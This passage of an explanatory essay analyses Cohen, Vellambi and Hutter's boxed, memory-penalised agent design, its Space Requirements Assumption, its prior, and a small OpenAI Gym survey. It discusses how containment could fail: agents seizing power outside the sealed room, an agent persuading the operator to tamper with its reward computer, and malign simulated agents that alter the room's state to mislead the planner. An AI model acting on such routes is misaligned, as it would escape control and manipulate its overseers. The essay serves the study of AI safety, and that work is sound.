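| 10,000 | 0.101 bits | 101 bits |
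| 1,000,000 | 0.001 bits | 1 bit |

If ν† has to store a million cells of the outside world, the memory penalty hardly delays learning. This would be much better than the speed penalty, which penalized the true model by 80,000 bits in the earlier example. But if a malign model needs only a few extra cells, the memory penalty could be much worse.

### Memory in the machine's rules

The 2020 version has a loophole. A Turing machine is in one of a fixed number of internal states, and its current state can carry information. Doubling the number of states lets the machine store one more bit without using a cell. With enough states, a version of ν† could represent the room and the relevant parts of the outside world in its current state and use no cells, which would make the assumption false as stated.

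Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, close this loophole by counting both kinds of memory. For a machine with S states,

space = ℓ + log₂ S

A machine with 1,000 cells and 1,024 states therefore has a space of 1,010. They also give the full prior, which the conference paper had left partly unspecified. It is proportional to

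β^space / (S² · N_S)

where N_S is the number of different machines with S states. They prove that this prior has finite entropy, as the theorem about exploration requires. The proof takes the logarithm of N_S to grow no faster than S, but by the count in the 2019 paper it grows like S log S. The result survives, because the extra factor of β^(log₂ S) makes the sum converge anyway.

The journal version also describes two variants meant to produce correct answers instead of convincing ones. In one, two agents in the sealed room argue for "yes" and "no" before the operator, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. Without the room, either agent could gain by seizing power outside and settling the debate in its own favour.

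The other variant is a precise version of Cohen's idea of scoring the agent by how well it helps the operator make predictions. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of an event and enters a probability c that it will happen. The agent's score is log c if the event happens and log(1 − c) if it doesn't. This seems to bring back a motive to influence the outside world, since the agent could try to make the forecasts come true. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by having the agent predict the record of outcomes as if its actions couldn't affect it. This removes the motive only as long as the agent keeps using that false assumption when it plans.

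### Evidence from the OpenAI Gym leaderboard

The only empirical check on the assumption is a small survey of existing programs from the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. Cohen and colleagues put the survey in an online appendix to the conference paper and later made it a section of the journal version.

In September 2019, Cohen and colleagues searched the leaderboard for programs that used neural networks and performed above the median. They measured a program's memory by the number of units in its widest hidden layer, and kept the program with the least memory for each task. They measured a task's size by the number of dimensions in its state. They excluded tasks in which the program receives raw pixels, and found no suitable program for several others.

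| Task | State dimensions | Width of network |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (continuous) | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 64 |
| Lunar Lander (continuous) | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| Bipedal Walker | 24 | 400 |
| Bipedal Walker (hardcore) | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger tasks tend to have wider networks, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. The two entries of 11 look like mistakes, since the standard Walker2d task gives a program 17 numbers and the standard Ant task gives it 111. Correcting both entries lowers the correlation only to about 0.85.

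The widths may not measure how much memory the tasks need. The two Bipedal Walker tasks have the same number of dimensions, but one's network is four times as wide as the other's. Programmers often choose widths such as 64 and 128 by habit, and nobody had tried to find the narrowest network that would work. The file names of five of the ten programs also refer to methods such as deep Q-learning, which learn which actions are good without modeling the environment.

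Cohen and colleagues say they don't claim to settle the matter and mainly wanted to show that the assumption can be tested. They suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no data of this kind. Such a comparison would test the assumption more directly, but it still wouldn't show whether a model could replace the larger environment with a short summary that is accurate enough.

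### Short summaries of the outside world

Between episodes, ν† has unlimited time and memory to work out what might happen over the coming year. A table of every possible conversation and its consequences would be far too large to take into the episode, but ν† might find a simple rule, such as that the stored rewards change only if the operator leaves the room determined to change them. A model that followed this rule could check the simulated operator's intentions, which are already in the ℓ cells, and output a reward of 1 whenever he was determined to tamper. This might take few or no extra cells.

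An agent that planned with this model would try to persuade the operator to tamper with the computer. Yet the model is benign by Cohen and colleagues' definition, because the operator's intentions are inside the room, and neither the assumption nor the theorem excludes it. The extra rule makes the model's program longer than ν\*'s, so a preference for short programs should keep it from leading, but the proof doesn't establish this.

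A more general problem is that the definition counts any function from states of the world to numbers between 0 and 1 as a real-world feature. Some such function takes the computer's record of the messages so far and gives the same rewards as ν†, with chance events in the room supplying any randomness. This function depends only on things inside the room, so even ν† would count as benign. Cohen and his co-authors clearly have more natural features in mind, such as the number the operator types. But then the assumption depends on which features are natural, much as the 2019 assumptions depended on which English descriptions are short.

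### Agents that deliberate between episodes

A malign simulator could keep an entire civilisation on the unlimited tape and let it deliberate for a million simulated years after every episode, stopping when the next one begins. The civilisation would use no memory during the episode, for the same reason that the real outside world uses none. The speed penalty, by contrast, would have counted every step of this deliberation.

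The simulated agents can influence the predictions only by leaving something in the ℓ cells. If they have invented their own method for predicting the room, they have to write it there, and it might take 50,000 cells. An honest machine with the same method built into its rules doesn't need those cells, so a severe memory penalty would favour it. This is an advantage over a simple preference for short programs, which might favour the agents.

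Alternatively, the malign machine could also have the honest method built in. The agents would then only have to edit the room's starting state before each episode, perhaps making the simulated operator dislike every plan except the ones that suit them. During the episode, the machine would run the honest simulation in the same number of cells as the honest machine. Its rules would also have to include the agents' world, which adds states. If the honest machine has 10,000 states and the agents' world adds 100, the journal version's measure of space rises by only 0.014. The main obstacle for this machine is its longer program.

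The Space Requirements Assumption covers only models that are accurate over the entire future, so it does not apply when simulated agents eventually make false predictions about what the agent actually does. Hutter's convergence result ensures that such models eventually stop leading, but the simulated agents may already have betrayed the agent by then. If the simulated agents are always accurate about what the agent does and mislead it only about the plans it rejects, the assumption may apply. In that case, it stipulates that their model uses more memory than μ. The intuition behind the assumption gives no reason to believe this, because the simulated agents' world can stay frozen on the unlimited tape while the episode runs.

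Unpenalized computation between episodes also helps honest models. Under a speed penalty, an honest program that tried every possible approximation would have almost no weight. Under the memory limit, it could try them all between episodes and keep the best one that fits in the ℓ cells. This search requires no intelligence, and therefore no agent. But the best approximation of a given size might itself contain an agent, which raises Christiano's question about the smallest circuit again. Cohen and colleagues compare their prior to the problem of finding the smallest circuit for a task.

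### Choosing between the two limits

A memory limit is a much more attractive way to exclude ν† if short summaries of the outside world don't work. In the example with 1,000 cells for the room and a million for the outside world, ν† then uses 1,001 times as much memory as ν\*. A designer raising a memory cap step by step could multiply it by ten each time and still stop before admitting ν†. For computation time, the ratio might be only 1.025. But if a summary of the outside world takes ten cells, the memory ratio falls to 1.01, and the designer has to raise the cap in small steps, as with a time limit.

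The memory limit is also a poor substitute for a time limit during the episode. A machine with 1,000 cells can pass through about 10³⁰¹ arrangements of 0s and 1s before it has to repeat one, so simulated agents that fit into the ℓ cells could think for practically as long as they wanted before each reward.

A designer could combine the limits, using the memory penalty against ν† and a speed penalty against long deliberation. The operator still wouldn't need to lose his memory. But the true model also has to simulate the outside world between episodes, so the speed penalty would lower its weight too. The designer would again need to know how much slower a malign simulator is than an honest model. Cohen and colleagues don't analyse this combination. They hope that someone will derive the Space Requirements Assumption from other reasonable assumptions, but nobody seems to have published a derivation.
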